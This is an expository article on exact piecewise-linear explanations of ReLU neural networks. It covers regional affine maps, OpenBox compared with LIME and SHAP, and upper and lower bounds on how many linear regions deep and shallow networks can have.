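# The limits of exact piecewise-linear explanations of neural networks

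## What is an exact piecewise-linear explanation?

An exact piecewise-linear explanation describes a neural network as a collection of linear formulas, each valid on its own region of the input space, that together give exactly the same output as the network. For a single input, the explanation is one list of weights and one constant. Multiplying each input value by its weight and adding the products and the constant gives the network's output exactly. Such explanations exist for a large family of networks, including many standard image classifiers.

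A neural network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units. A unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant called the bias. Training adjusts the weights and biases to fit a set of examples, and afterwards they stay fixed. In matrix notation a layer computes $Wx + b$, which is an affine function: a linear function plus a constant. (Most of the literature writes "piecewise linear" where "piecewise affine" would be more accurate, and the two mean the same thing here.)

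Stacking affine layers only produces another affine function, so networks apply a nonlinear activation function between layers. A common choice is ReLU, the rectified linear unit, which computes $\max(0, z)$, leaving positive numbers unchanged and replacing negative ones with zero. A ReLU unit is on when its input is positive and off otherwise. The activation pattern of an input is the list of which units are on and which are off, and a linear region is a full-dimensional set of inputs that share one pattern. Because no unit switches within a linear region, the network computes a single affine function there.

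### From layers to one weight matrix

Write $h_0 = x$ for the input and $z_l = W_l h_{l-1} + b_l$ for what layer $l$ computes before the activation function. The ReLU step is then a multiplication, $h_l = D_l z_l$, where $D_l$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. Cheng, Na and Li (2026), in *REALM*, point out that changes in these masks are the network's only source of nonlinearity. Hold the masks constant and everything multiplies through. With two hidden layers the output is

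$$f(x) = W_3 D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1\,x \;+\; W_3 D_2 W_2 D_1 b_1 + W_3 D_2 b_2 + b_3 .$$

The product in front of $x$ is the weight matrix of the region's affine map, and the remaining terms are its bias. Each layer's bias is multiplied by all the later masks and weights, so the map's bias changes from region to region, as its weight matrix does.

For a network of any depth, Wei, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *AffineLens*, prove the same thing by induction. Suppose that $z_{l-1} = A_{l-1}x + c_{l-1}$ holds on the region. Then $z_l = A_l x + c_l$, with

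$$A_l = W_l D_{l-1} A_{l-1}, \qquad c_l = W_l D_{l-1} c_{l-1} + b_l ,$$

starting from $A_1 = W_1$ and $c_1 = b_1$.

This recursion also gives the borders of the region. Unit $i$ of layer $l$ is on when row $i$ of $A_l x + c_l$ is positive, and off when it is zero or negative. Either condition is a linear inequality in the input, so it restricts the input to one side of a hyperplane. The region is the set of inputs that satisfy all these inequalities, which makes it a convex polyhedron. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) counts one inequality per hidden unit, though in practice many are redundant. An inequality from a deeper layer holds only under the masks of the layers before it. When the border of a second-layer unit crosses the border of a first-layer unit, it usually bends, because a different $A_2$ applies on the other side.

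*Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) identifies the region's weight matrix $A$ with the network's Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of outputs with respect to inputs. Standard deep-learning software computes the Jacobian automatically. Subtracting $Ax$ from the output then gives the bias.

### A network with two hidden units

Take two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

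$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = 2h_1 - h_2 + 0.5 .$$

The lines $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ and $x_1 = x_2$ cross at (0.5, 0.5) and divide the plane into four wedges.

| $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Where | Affine map |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | $x_1 + x_2 > 1$ and $x_1 > x_2$ | $y = x_1 + 3x_2 - 1.5$ |
| on | off | $x_1 + x_2 > 1$ and $x_1 \le x_2$ | $y = 2x_1 + 2x_2 - 1.5$ |
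| off | on | $x_1 + x_2 \le 1$ and $x_1 > x_2$ | $y = -x_1 + x_2 + 0.5$ |
| off | off | $x_1 + x_2 \le 1$ and $x_1 \le x_2$ | $y = 0.5$ |

At the input (1, 0.5) both units are on, each with the value 0.5, so the network outputs 2(0.5) − 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. The map for that region is $2(x_1 + x_2 - 1) - (x_1 - x_2) + 0.5$, which simplifies to $x_1 + 3x_2 - 1.5$ and also gives 1 + 1.5 − 1.5 = 1.0. If $x_2$ rises to 1.2, the second unit switches off, the map becomes $2x_1 + 2x_2 - 1.5$, and the output is 2.9. The old map would incorrectly give 3.1 at this new input.

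The two maps agree on the border. At (1, 1), for example, both give 2.5, because ReLU has a kink but no jump. The weights, though, jump from (1, 3) to (2, 2) across the border, however small the step. Increasing $x_1$ raises the output in two of the network's regions, lowers it in another, and has no effect in the last, so no single description of its effect holds for the whole network.

In this example each pattern has its own map, but different patterns can share a map. If the output did not depend on $h_2$, the four patterns would have only two different maps. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) gives a more extreme case, in which ReLUs zero out an entire layer and many patterns give the same affine function. Researchers don't all define a linear region the same way. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025)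 sets out six definitions, two of which depend on how the network is wired and four only on the function it computes. The choice matters a good deal for counting regions but hardly matters for explaining a prediction, because the weights and bias at a given input are the same under each definition, except at borders between regions.

### OpenBox and its approximate rivals

The best-known method for explaining a prediction with a linear formula is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It treats the network as a black box, so it works on any classifier. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by greying out patches of an image, and runs the model on each. Then it fits a linear model with only a handful of features to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. This linear model approximates the classifier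 near that input, and the user decides how near by setting the width of the neighbourhood. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) found in *s-LIME* that the linear model may degenerate as the width goes to zero, so a narrower neighbourhood does not always give a more accurate fit.

A piecewise-affine network makes the sampling unnecessary for anyone with access to its weights. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) introduces a method based on this, called OpenBox. OpenBox runs each training example through the network and records its activation pattern. For each new pattern, it computes the region's affine map and the inequalities that define the region, then adds both to a list. The result is a set of linear classifiers, each paired with the region where it applies. The list covers only regions that contain training data,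 though a user can add an entry when a new input falls in a region not on the list.

A classifier usually ends with a softmax, which turns the class scores into probabilities. Softmax is not piecewise affine, so the affine map describes the scores instead of the probabilities. The map still determines the ratio between any two class probabilities, because the logarithm of that ratio is the difference between the two scores. Within a region this difference is affine, so the boundary between the two classes is flat.

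Chu and colleagues require an interpretation to be exact, meaning that the interpretable model is mathematically equivalent to the network, and consistent, meaning that similar inputs receive similar interpretations. OpenBox is exact by construction, but it guarantees consistency only within a region, where all inputs share one explanation. Two nearly identical inputs on opposite sides of a border can still get different weights, as the jump from (1, 3) to (2, 2) shows.

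Chu and colleagues compared OpenBox with LIME on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale pictures of clothing. The networks were tiny, with ten hidden units, and classified images as ankle boots or bags in one task and as coats or pullovers in a second, harder one. LIME could not finish the full test sets within 24 hours, so the comparison used 600 sampled images for each task. OpenBox reproduced the network's predicted probabilities on every image. LIME's linear models did not match them on some images in the easier task and were far off in the harder one, and they sometimes produced "probabilities" below 0 or above 1.

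One test of consistency compared the weight vector for each image with the one for its nearest neighbour. OpenBox gave identical vectors for about half the images, while LIME's vectors were clearly less similar. Another test set the top-weighted pixels to zero. On average, this changed the prediction more with OpenBox's pixels than with LIME's.

The pixel test is the most informative of these three results because its outcome was not guaranteed. Blanking out pixels can push an image into another region, where the weights no longer apply. The match in probabilities mainly checks the code, because it confirms an algebraic identity. The consistency figure depends on how often neighbours share a region, and a network with ten hidden units is close to the most favourable case.

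Later work uses the exact maps to evaluate approximate methods. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) rewrites a network as an equivalent decision tree whose leaves hold the regional maps. It distinguishes a feature's effect (its weight) from its contribution (the weight times the feature's value). At (1, 0.5) in the example above, $x_2$ has an effect of 3 and a contribution of 1.5. The paper then compares exact contributions with those from LIME and two other popular methods, SHAP and BreakDown. SHAP divides a prediction among the features using an idea from game theory. BreakDown fixes the features one at a time and records how the average prediction changes. The relative differences ranged from about 150% to 550% on regression tasks and reached thousands of per cent on classification tasks.

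Part of the gap in those figures arises because the methods measure contributions from different baselines. SHAP and BreakDown start from the model's output at an average input, whereas the exact map starts from an input of all zeros. When Monke and colleagues trained a small network to compute the absolute value of a single number, the exact maps had the correct slopes of −1 and +1, and SHAP and BreakDown differed from them only by a constant offset of 0.5.

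An input's contribution depends on where its zero point is set. If we measure $x_2$ from 0.5 instead of from 0, the map $x_1 + 3x_2 - 1.5$ becomes $x_1 + 3x_2'$, and the second input's contribution at (1, 0.5) drops from 1.5 to 0, although the function stays the same. So the regional map's weights are "ground truth" for a given set of input variables, but the contributions are "ground truth" only relative to a choice of zero point.

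### Exact is not the same as readable

A correct list of weights can be too long for a person to use. Before OpenBox existed, Ribeiro and colleagues argued that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, no one can be expected to understand the reason for it, even if they can see every weight. LIME deliberately gives up some accuracy to keep its lists short and readable. An exact map doesn't make that trade, and for a 28-by-28 image it has 784 weights per class.

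Chu and colleagues plotted those weights as pictures. The pictures for boots and bags were easy to read, with the heel and ankle of the boot standing out, but those for coats and pullovers were cluttered. Retraining the network with constraints that kept weights non-negative and mostly zero made the pictures clearer, so that collars and shoulders stood out, and barely changed test accuracy (0.867 against 0.868). But retraining changes the network, so the cluttered pictures are still the accurate ones for a model already in use.

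The map also does not explain why the input falls in its region. The region's inequalities explain this exactly, and OpenBox reports them too, but each inequality is another weight vector over all the pixels. The decision trees of Monke and colleagues have the same problem, since every branch tests a weighted sum of all the features. They concede that their trees are "too complex to understand" without further simplification.

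### Which components keep the description intact

The same derivation works for any network whose components are all piecewise affine, including those without ReLU. A component is piecewise affine if finitely many polyhedra cover its inputs and it acts as a fixed affine function on each of them. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018) show in *Mad Max* that many standard components qualify, and they write out the resulting formulas for convolutional and residual networks. A matrix replaces each component, and for some components the activation pattern must record a little more than on or off.

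| Component | What replaces it within a region | What the pattern records |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution, average pooling | A fixed matrix, the same everywhere | Nothing |
| Leaky ReLU (a small slope instead of zero for negative inputs) | A diagonal matrix of ones and small slopes | The sign of each input |
| Absolute value | A diagonal matrix of 1s and −1s | The sign of each input |
| Max pooling (keeps the largest value in each window) | A matrix that copies one entry per window | Which entry is largest |
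| Maxout (takes the largest of several affine functions) | The weights and bias of the largest function | Which function is largest |
| Residual connection (adds a block's input to its output) | The block's matrix plus the identity matrix | Only the block's own pattern |

The region stays a polyhedron in every case. Requiring one entry to be the largest in its window means comparing affine functions of the input, and each comparison is a linear inequality. Wei and colleagues' software supports most of these components, as well as batch normalisation with frozen statistics.

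Networks combine such parts by adding them or by feeding one into another, and both operations preserve the property. Let $f$ and $g$ be piecewise affine. For a sum, each region of $f$ intersects each region of $g$ in a polyhedron (possibly empty), on which both functions are affine, so $f + g$ is too. For a composition $g(f(x))$, consider a region where $f(x) = Ax + c$ and the inputs in it that $f$ sends into a particular region of $g$. The linear inequalities that define that region of $g$, applied to $Ax + c$, are also linear in $x$, so these inputs form a polyhedron. If $g(u) = Bu + d$ there, the composition is $BAx + Bc + d$, which is affine. Repeating the argument layer by layer covers a feed-forward network of any depth. Multiplication does not generally preserve the property, because the product of two affine functions of the input is in general quadratic, and dividing the input space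 into smaller regions does not make a quadratic affine.

Exact explanations run into two kinds of limit. First, a network can have far too many regions to list. Cheng and colleagues warn that a trained network may give almost every input its own pattern, which leaves little basis for comparing explanations. Second, some components leave no regions at all. The activation function tanh, for example, is a smooth curve with no straight stretch, so no fixed slope and constant can reproduce it exactly over any range of inputs, however small.

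## How fast can the number of regions grow?

Regions are easiest to count in a network with one hidden layer. Each ReLU unit switches on or off where $w \cdot x + b = 0$. These points form a line when there are two inputs, a plane when there are three, and a hyperplane, which is a flat surface of dimension $d-1$, when there are $d$. The hyperplanes cut the input space into the network's linear regions, so the most regions that $n$ units can produce is the largest number of pieces that $n$ hyperplanes can make.

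### One hidden layer

A theorem that the mathematician Thomas Zaslavsky proved in 1975 gives the answer. In $d$ dimensions, $n$ hyperplanes make at most

$$R(n,d) = \sum_{j=0}^{d} \binom{n}{j}$$

pieces, where $\binom{n}{j}$ is the number of ways to choose $j$ of the $n$ hyperplanes.

*On the number of response regions of deep feedforward networks with piecewise linear activations* (Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio, 2013) uses the theorem to compare shallow and deep networks, and sketches a proof for lines in a plane. If a new line crosses $m$ existing lines at different points, those points divide it into $m+1$ segments. Each segment splits one existing region in two, so the line adds $m+1$ regions. Starting from the undivided plane, the counts run 1, 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on, and 100 lines give 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5,051. The same reasoning works in $d$ dimensions, where $n$ hyperplanes cut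 a new one into at most $R(n,d-1)$ pieces. Each piece splits a region, so $R(n+1,d) = R(n,d) + R(n,d-1)$. In ten dimensions, 100 hyperplanes make up to about $1.9 \times 10^{13}$ regions.

The number of regions is largest when the hyperplanes are in general position. For lines in a plane, this means that no two are parallel and no three meet at a point. *On the Number of Regions of Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Goujon, Etemadi and Unser, 2023) points out that randomly chosen hyperplanes satisfy such conditions almost surely. A network with one hidden layer therefore usually has the maximum number of regions over the whole input space, though many of them may lie far from any realistic input.

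When $n$ is much larger than $d$, the last term dominates the sum and the count grows roughly as $n^d/d!$, which is polynomial in the layer's width with the input dimension as the exponent. Going from 100 to 200 units multiplies the maximum by about 4 in the plane (to 20,101) and by about 1,200 in ten dimensions. Activation functions with more kinks don't change the pattern much, because each extra kink adds only one parallel hyperplane per unit. With two kinks per unit, the bound of Goujon and colleagues for 100 units in the plane is 20,001.

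The input dimension limits how independently the units can switch. With a single input, if one unit is on above 0 and another is on above 1, the second is never on without the first, so only three of the four activation patterns occur. Hu and Zhang (2018), in *Nearly-tight Bounds on Linear Regions of Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, trace this limit to linear dependence. When there are more units than inputs, the units' weight vectors can't all be linearly independent, so some combinations of on and off are impossible.

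If there are at least as many inputs as units, every pattern can occur and the sum equals $2^n$. The networks with ten hidden units on which Chu and colleagues tested OpenBox could have up to $2^{10}$ = 1,024 regions. A single layer of 784 units on the same 784-pixel images could have $2^{784}$, or about $10^{236}$. Growth that is polynomial in width can still be very fast when the degree of the polynomial is the number of pixels.

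### How depth multiplies regions

With few inputs, depth allows much faster growth than width. The standard example takes a single input between 0 and 1 and uses two ReLU units to compute the tent map,

$$T(x) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\text{ReLU}\!\left(x - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

From 0 to 1/2, only the first unit is on, so $T(x) = 2x$. From 1/2 to 1, both are on, so $T(x) = 2x - 4(x - \tfrac12) = 2 - 2x$. The graph therefore rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, applies one more ReLU to the result, which changes the output only outside the interval from 0 to 1.

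The tent map $T$ stretches the left half of the interval over the whole interval, and does the same to the right half in reverse. If a later part of the network computes a function $g$, then $g(T(x))$ contains two half-width copies of $g$, the second one mirrored. Applying $T$ to its own output therefore gives two narrow tents side by side, with four straight pieces, slopes of +4 and −4, and kinks at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. Each further application doubles the number of pieces, so $k$ applications give $2^k$ pieces.

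Each application of the tent map adds only one layer of two units. The map's output stays between 0 and 1, so it is a valid input to the next copy, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the two units in one layer, the next layer computes $\text{ReLU}(2h_1 - 4h_2)$ and $\text{ReLU}(2h_1 - 4h_2 - \tfrac12)$. Ten such layers have 20 units and produce 1,024 pieces. A single hidden layer of 20 units has at most 20 kinks, and therefore 21 pieces. The two networks are equal in size, with 61 weights and biases each, counting those set to zero. A single hidden layer would need 1,023 units to produce as many pieces as the deep network.

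Telgarsky explains that adding functions at most adds their numbers of pieces, while composing them can multiply those numbers. Suppose $f$ has $a$ pieces and $g$ has $b$. The sum $f + g$ can only have a kink where $f$ or $g$ has one, so it has at most $a + b$ pieces. In $f(g(x))$, the values of $g$ on each of its pieces can cover all the pieces of $f$, so the composition can have up to $ab$ pieces. Widening a layer gives the network more functions to add, and deepening the network gives it more to compose.

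A shallow network needs many more units than a deep one even to approximate the folded function. Telgarsky placed $2^k$ evenly spaced points on the interval and labeled them alternately 0 and 1. A network with two units in each of $2k$ layers labels every point correctly (each tent takes two layers here because of the extra ReLU). For $k = 43$, this network has 172 units. Any two-layer network with at most 524,288 units per layer gets at least a sixth of the points wrong. According to the survey *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026), Telgarsky's 2016 version of the result also covers some convolutional networks and boosted decision trees.

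The ten-layer tent network is hard to explain. Its regional maps are exact, but each holds only on an interval of width 1/1,024, and the weight alternates between +1,024 and −1,024 from one interval to the next. Changing the input by a thousandth can therefore reverse the sign of the explanation. But the 1,024 maps use only these two weights and otherwise differ only in their biases, so a large number of regions doesn't imply an equally large variety of behaviour. Similarly, Pascanu and colleagues point out that the regions of deep networks generally share parameters, so a network can't choose the slope in each region separately.

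### Folding with several inputs

The year before Telgarsky's note, Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, published a folding construction that works for any number of inputs. It divides the $n$ units of a layer into $d$ groups, one for each input, with $p = \lfloor n/d \rfloor$ units per group. (The brackets mean rounding down, and the construction ignores any leftover units.) Each group computes a zigzag of its own input,

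$$\text{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x-1) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(x-2) - \cdots ,$$

which runs between 0 and 1 a total of $p$ times as $x$ goes from 0 to $p$. With $p = 2$ this is the tent map on a different scale. Together the $d$ zigzags fold a grid of $p^d$ cubes onto a single unit cube. Later layers receive only the position within that cube, so any cut they make appears in all $p^d$ cubes of the grid at once.

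The next layer folds the unit cube again, which multiplies the number of copies by another $p^d$. The last hidden layer doesn't fold. It cuts the cube with hyperplanes in general position, and every copy inherits the cuts. For $L$ hidden layers of widths $n_1, \dots, n_L$, each at least $d$, Montúfar and colleagues conclude that some choice of weights gives at least

$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{L-1} \left\lfloor \frac{n_i}{d} \right\rfloor^{d}\right) \sum_{j=0}^{d} \binom{n_L}{j}$$

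regions. The sum on the right is Zaslavsky's count for the last layer. The product has one factor for every earlier layer, and this is where the exponential dependence on depth comes from. If all layers have width $n$, the product is $\lfloor n/d \rfloor^{d(L-1)}$, with the width in the base and the depth in the exponent. The layers need at least $2d$ units for this to work, since otherwise each factor is 1.

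Pascanu and colleagues had earlier proved a general lower bound with the factor $\lfloor n_i/d \rfloor$, without the exponent in $\lfloor n_i/d \rfloor^d$. For a network with two inputs and five layers of ten units, the exponent raises the guaranteed number of regions from 35,000 to 21,875,000. A network with the same two inputs and all 50 units in one hidden layer has at most 1,276 regions.

Depth also helps when the layers are very narrow. For two-dimensional input, the table compares stacked hidden layers of four units each to a single hidden layer with the same total number of units. Pascanu and colleagues give the figures for two and three layers, and the others follow from the same formulas.

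| Hidden layers of 4 units | Total units | Regions that folding can produce | Most regions with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 11 | 11 |
| 2 | 8 | 44 | 37 |
| 3 | 12 | 176 | 79 |
| 5 | 20 | 2,816 | 211 |
| 10 | 40 | 2,883,584 | 821 |

*Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2018) improves on these constructions, raising the factor for each layer to $(\lfloor n_i/d \rfloor + 1)^d$ when every layer has at least $3d$ units. For a single input, it gives the exact maximum number of regions, the product of $n_i + 1$ over all layers. Six layers of three units can therefore produce $4^6$ = 4,096 pieces with 18 units, four times as many as the tent construction produces with 20.

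### Upper bounds: 49 or 40?

A lower bound does not limit how many regions other weights could produce. Counting activation patterns gives the crudest upper bound. A network with $N$ units has at most $2^N$ patterns, so it has at most $2^N$ regions.

Applying Zaslavsky's theorem layer by layer gives a better bound. Take a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three units each. The first layer makes at most 7 regions. Inside each region, the first layer is an affine map, so the units of the second layer cut the region along at most three straight lines, into at most 7 pieces. The network therefore has at most 7 × 7 = 49 regions, compared with the bound of $2^6$ = 64 from counting patterns. Su and Liu (2026), in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, call 49 the "theoretical maximum" for this network, but no choice of weights reaches it, because the upper bound of Serra and colleagues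 is 40.

Reaching the product of 49 would require the second layer to cut every first-layer region in two independent directions. It cannot do this where only one first-layer unit is on, because the first layer's output there has the form $(h_1, 0, 0)$. Only one number varies, so the layer maps the two-dimensional region onto a line. Each second-layer unit switches at no more than one point on that line, so the three units cut it into at most 4 pieces. In the input plane, these cuts are parallel lines.

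To get the highest total, we need as few of these squashed regions as possible. Three lines in general position enclose a triangle, and 7 of the 8 possible patterns occur. The missing pattern is the opposite of the triangle's, so the best case has all three units on inside the triangle and no region with every unit off. In a region with every unit off, the first layer's output would be constant and the second layer couldn't cut it. The three regions that share an edge with the triangle then have two units on, and the three that touch it only at a corner have one.

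| First-layer units on | Number of regions | First layer maps each region to | Pieces per region after the second layer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | part of a plane | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 3 | part of a plane | 7 | 21 |
| 1 | 3 | part of a line | 4 | 12 |

The total is 7 + 21 + 12 = 40. The general formula of Serra and colleagues is

$$\sum_{(j_1,\dots,j_L)} \; \prod_{l=1}^{L} \binom{n_l}{j_l}, \qquad 0 \le j_l \le \min(d,\; n_1 - j_1,\; \dots,\; n_{l-1} - j_{l-1},\; n_l).$$

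For every layer but the last, $j_l$ is the number of units that are off, and the remaining $n_l - j_l$ units limit how many independent directions the later layers can cut. In the example, $j_1$ runs from 0 to 2. When $j_1$ is 0 or 1, $j_2$ also runs from 0 to 2, and its terms sum to 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. When $j_1 = 2$, only one unit is on, so $j_2$ stops at 1 and its terms sum to 1 + 3 = 4. Multiplying these sums by $\binom{3}{0} = 1$, $\binom{3}{1} = 3$ and $\binom{3}{2} = 3$ for $j_1 = 0$, 1 and 2 gives the rows of the table.

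*A Framework for the construction of upper bounds* (Hinz and van de Geer, 2018) turns this bookkeeping into a general method. The method counts regions by the dimension of their images and uses matrices to update the counts from layer to layer. In one example, three units on a plane produce one region that shrinks to a point, three that map to lines and three that stay two-dimensional. A second layer of three units could cut those into at most 1 + 12 + 21 = 34 regions. Because the limit depends on the dimensions of the images, reversing which side of each line is "on" can lower it.

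Serra and colleagues prove that their bound is exact for networks with one hidden layer, and for networks with a single input and at least three units in every layer. In other cases, including the example with 40, the true maximum may be lower. The remaining uncertainty can be large. Hinz and van de Geer report that for very wide layers the simple product bound exceeds the lower bound of Montúfar and colleagues by a factor of up to $e^{d(L-1)}$, which is about 3,000 for two inputs and five layers. That factor doesn't depend on the width, so both bounds give the same growth rate for the maximum as the layers widen.

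### When depth does not help

Later layers cannot recover dimensions lost in an early layer, so a narrow layer near the input restricts every layer after it. Serra and colleagues call this the bottleneck effect. For example, if the first layer has a single unit, every later hyperplane is parallel to the first. With six units in two layers and at least four inputs, their bound on the number of regions is 57 for four units followed by two, 42 for three followed by three, and 22 for two followed by four.

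The same effect reverses the advantage of depth when a network has at least as many inputs as hidden units. Serra and colleagues prove that one hidden layer can then have more regions than the same units arranged in several layers of equal width. A single layer can already produce every activation pattern, whereas in a deep network the units that are off in one layer reduce the number of dimensions in which the next layer's input can vary. Depth can therefore increase the maximum number of regions only when there are more hidden units than inputs.

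Counting parameters instead of units also makes depth look less powerful, at least for wide networks. In *Tight Asymptotic Bounds on the Maximum Number of Linear Regions*, Su and Liu (2026) show that for a fixed number of inputs $d$ and hidden layers $T$, the maximum number of regions of a ReLU network grows with the number of parameters $\Lambda$ as $\Lambda^{d\lceil T/2 \rceil}$, where the brackets mean rounding up. The exponent is therefore $d$ for one or two hidden layers and $2d$ for three. Adding a second layer doesn't raise the exponent because two adjacent wide layers need a weight for every pair of units between them, so widening both uses up the parameters quickly.

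### These are maxima over all weights

These bounds describe the most regions an architecture can produce with ideally chosen weights, but a network of any size can have just one region. For example, if every weight in the first layer is zero, no unit ever switches as the input changes. Less trivially, if the biases are large enough to keep every unit on for all realistic inputs, the network is a single affine function on those inputs.

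The tent network shows how sensitive the number of pieces can be to the weights. Suppose we halve the weights that combine each pair of units, from 2 and −4 to 1 and −2, and change nothing else. The tent now peaks at 1/2 instead of 1. The second unit in each layer switches on only for inputs above 1/2, so from the second layer on it never switches on. The network still has ten layers and 20 units, but the number of pieces falls from 1,024 to 2.

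High region counts don't require perfectly tuned weights. Montúfar and colleagues observe that every region has positive volume, so a small enough change to the weights can't remove any of them. Random weights therefore have some chance of giving at least as many regions as any particular construction, though Montúfar and colleagues concede that this chance may be very small. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) found that the counts in practice are far below the exponential maximum, even after training.

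## How many regions do real networks have, and can they be counted?

Hanin and Rolnick proved that in a newly initialised network, whose weights are still random, the average number of regions crossed by a straight line through the input space grows in proportion to the total number of units. A network with three hidden layers of 32 units could cut a line into as many as 33³ = 35,937 regions, but at initialisation a typical line crosses only about 96, one for each unit.

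They also found that the average distance from an input to the nearest boundary is inversely proportional to the number of units. In a network with ten times as many units, the nearest boundary is about ten times closer on average, so the exact explanation of a prediction typically holds over a tenth of the distance.

### Why depth drops out

Along a line, a new region begins wherever a unit switches on or off. Write the unit's input as $z(x) - b$, where $z(x)$ is the weighted sum from the previous layer and $b$ is a random threshold (the bias with its sign reversed). The unit switches each time the graph of $z$ crosses the height $b$. If $b$ has probability density $\rho$, never larger than $C$, then the expected number of crossings on an interval is

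$$\int |z'(x)|\,\rho(z(x))\,dx \;\le\; C \int |z'(x)|\,dx .$$

The integral on the right is the total distance that $z$ travels up and down. A unit can therefore switch many times only if $z$ is steep, or if $b$ happens to lie in a narrow band where $z$ oscillates. The tent network of the previous section is steep because its slope doubles with every layer and reaches 1,024.

Standard initialisation prevents this by drawing each weight with a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to the unit, which keeps the typical gradient about the same size in every layer. A unit in the tenth layer then switches about as often along a line as a unit in the first, and adds about as many regions. The number of regions along the line therefore depends only on the total number of units, at least in wide networks, where the units of a layer behave almost independently.

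### From lines to the whole input space

In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, the same two researchers extend the result to full-dimensional regions. Take a network with $N$ units and $d$ inputs, and a large enough cube $C$ in the input space. Then

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{number of regions in } C]}{\text{volume of } C} \;\le\; \begin{cases} (TN)^d/d! & \text{if } N \ge d,\\ 2^N & \text{if } N \le d. \end{cases}$$

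The theorem assumes that the weights are random and have a probability density, and that the biases have a density conditional on the weights. It also assumes bounds on the average size of every unit's gradient and on how tightly the biases cluster around particular values. The constant $T$ depends on these two bounds. Depth can still affect $T$, because the gradient bound in a newly initialised network with layers of equal width depends on the ratio of depth to width. The theorem does not cover networks with shared weights, such as convolutional ones, though Hanin and Rolnick expect a similar result for them.

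For a network with $N$ units and $d$ inputs, a heuristic version of the argument gives an average of about $N^d/d!$ regions over the whole input space when $N$ is much larger than $d$. A single hidden layer of $N$ units has about as many. With two inputs, this is about $N^2/2$.

The theorem allows the weights to be correlated, so it also covers trained networks, whose weights are random because their starting weights were. But nothing guarantees that the two bounds stay moderate during training, so we need experiments to find out whether the count stays low.

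### What training does to the count

Hanin and Rolnick trained small fully connected networks, such as one with three layers of 20 units, on MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They counted the regions on planes through the origin and two training images. For a network with $N$ units, the count began near $N^2/2$, or 1,800 for 60 units, then dipped slightly and recovered over 20 passes through the data.

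An easy task might not need many regions, so they also tested tasks where having more could help. A network with three layers of 32 units learned MNIST with some of the labels replaced by random ones, which it could only memorise. Along lines through the origin and a digit, the number of regions stayed close to the predicted 96 and rose slightly as the share of random labels grew. The same architecture then memorised random labels for random points in the plane. The prediction for this task was 96²/2 = 4,608 regions, and training raised the count by no more than a small factor. The folding construction of Montúfar and colleagues would give these layers about 35 million regions. Different learning rates and weight scales gave similar results, except that some settings made learning fail.

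### Why "few" can still mean 10²⁸

All these counts come from lines and planes, where $d$ is 1 or 2. The formula $N^d/d!$ gives a 96-unit network 96 regions on a line, 4,608 in a plane and 147,456 in three dimensions. MNIST images have 784 dimensions, so a 96-unit network that takes them as input has more inputs than units. In that case the theorem's bound is $2^N$, or about 8 × 10²⁸ regions for 96 units. A single hidden layer of randomly weighted units reaches this bound.

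Larger networks have more units than the input has pixels, but they still have far too many regions to list, because the number of pixels is the exponent in $N^d/d!$. For 10,000 units and 784 inputs, this expression is more than 10¹²⁰⁵. By Hanin and Rolnick's result, listing every region is therefore plausible for a network with two or three inputs but infeasible for an image classifier.

### Regions near the data

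A person who wants to explain predictions on realistic inputs cares mostly about the regions around those inputs. Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, measure how densely boundaries fill the space there. They add a little random noise to the biases, take a small ball around an input, and divide the average area of boundary inside the ball by the ball's volume. Local complexity is the limit of this ratio as the ball shrinks, averaged over the data. It is approximately

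$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[\,\|\nabla z_i(x)\|\;\rho_i(z_i(x))\,\big],$$

where the sum runs over the units that can affect the output. This is the crossing formula from above, with a gradient in place of a slope. Computing it takes only gradients at sampled inputs, so the measurement covers all 784 dimensions without listing a single region. The result is a density, though, and doesn't convert into a count.

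Patel and Montúfar trained a four-layer network with 200 units per layer on 1,000 MNIST images, starting from weights twice the usual size. Late in training, the local complexity dropped while the network became more robust to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool it. They also link the two by proving that, up to constants that depend on the network, low local complexity forces the average gradient over the data to be small. These constants can change during training, and Patel and Montúfar report cases in which local complexity and gradient size moved together less closely.

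A late drop in the number of regions near the data is compatible with the steady counts that Hanin and Rolnick found. They counted regions across infinite planes, so a boundary that moves away from the data still adds to the count. Patel and Montúfar set out to explain earlier experiments in which region boundaries moved this way and gathered around the decision boundary. If this movement is common, long training makes exact explanations valid over wider neighbourhoods even when the total number of regions barely changes.

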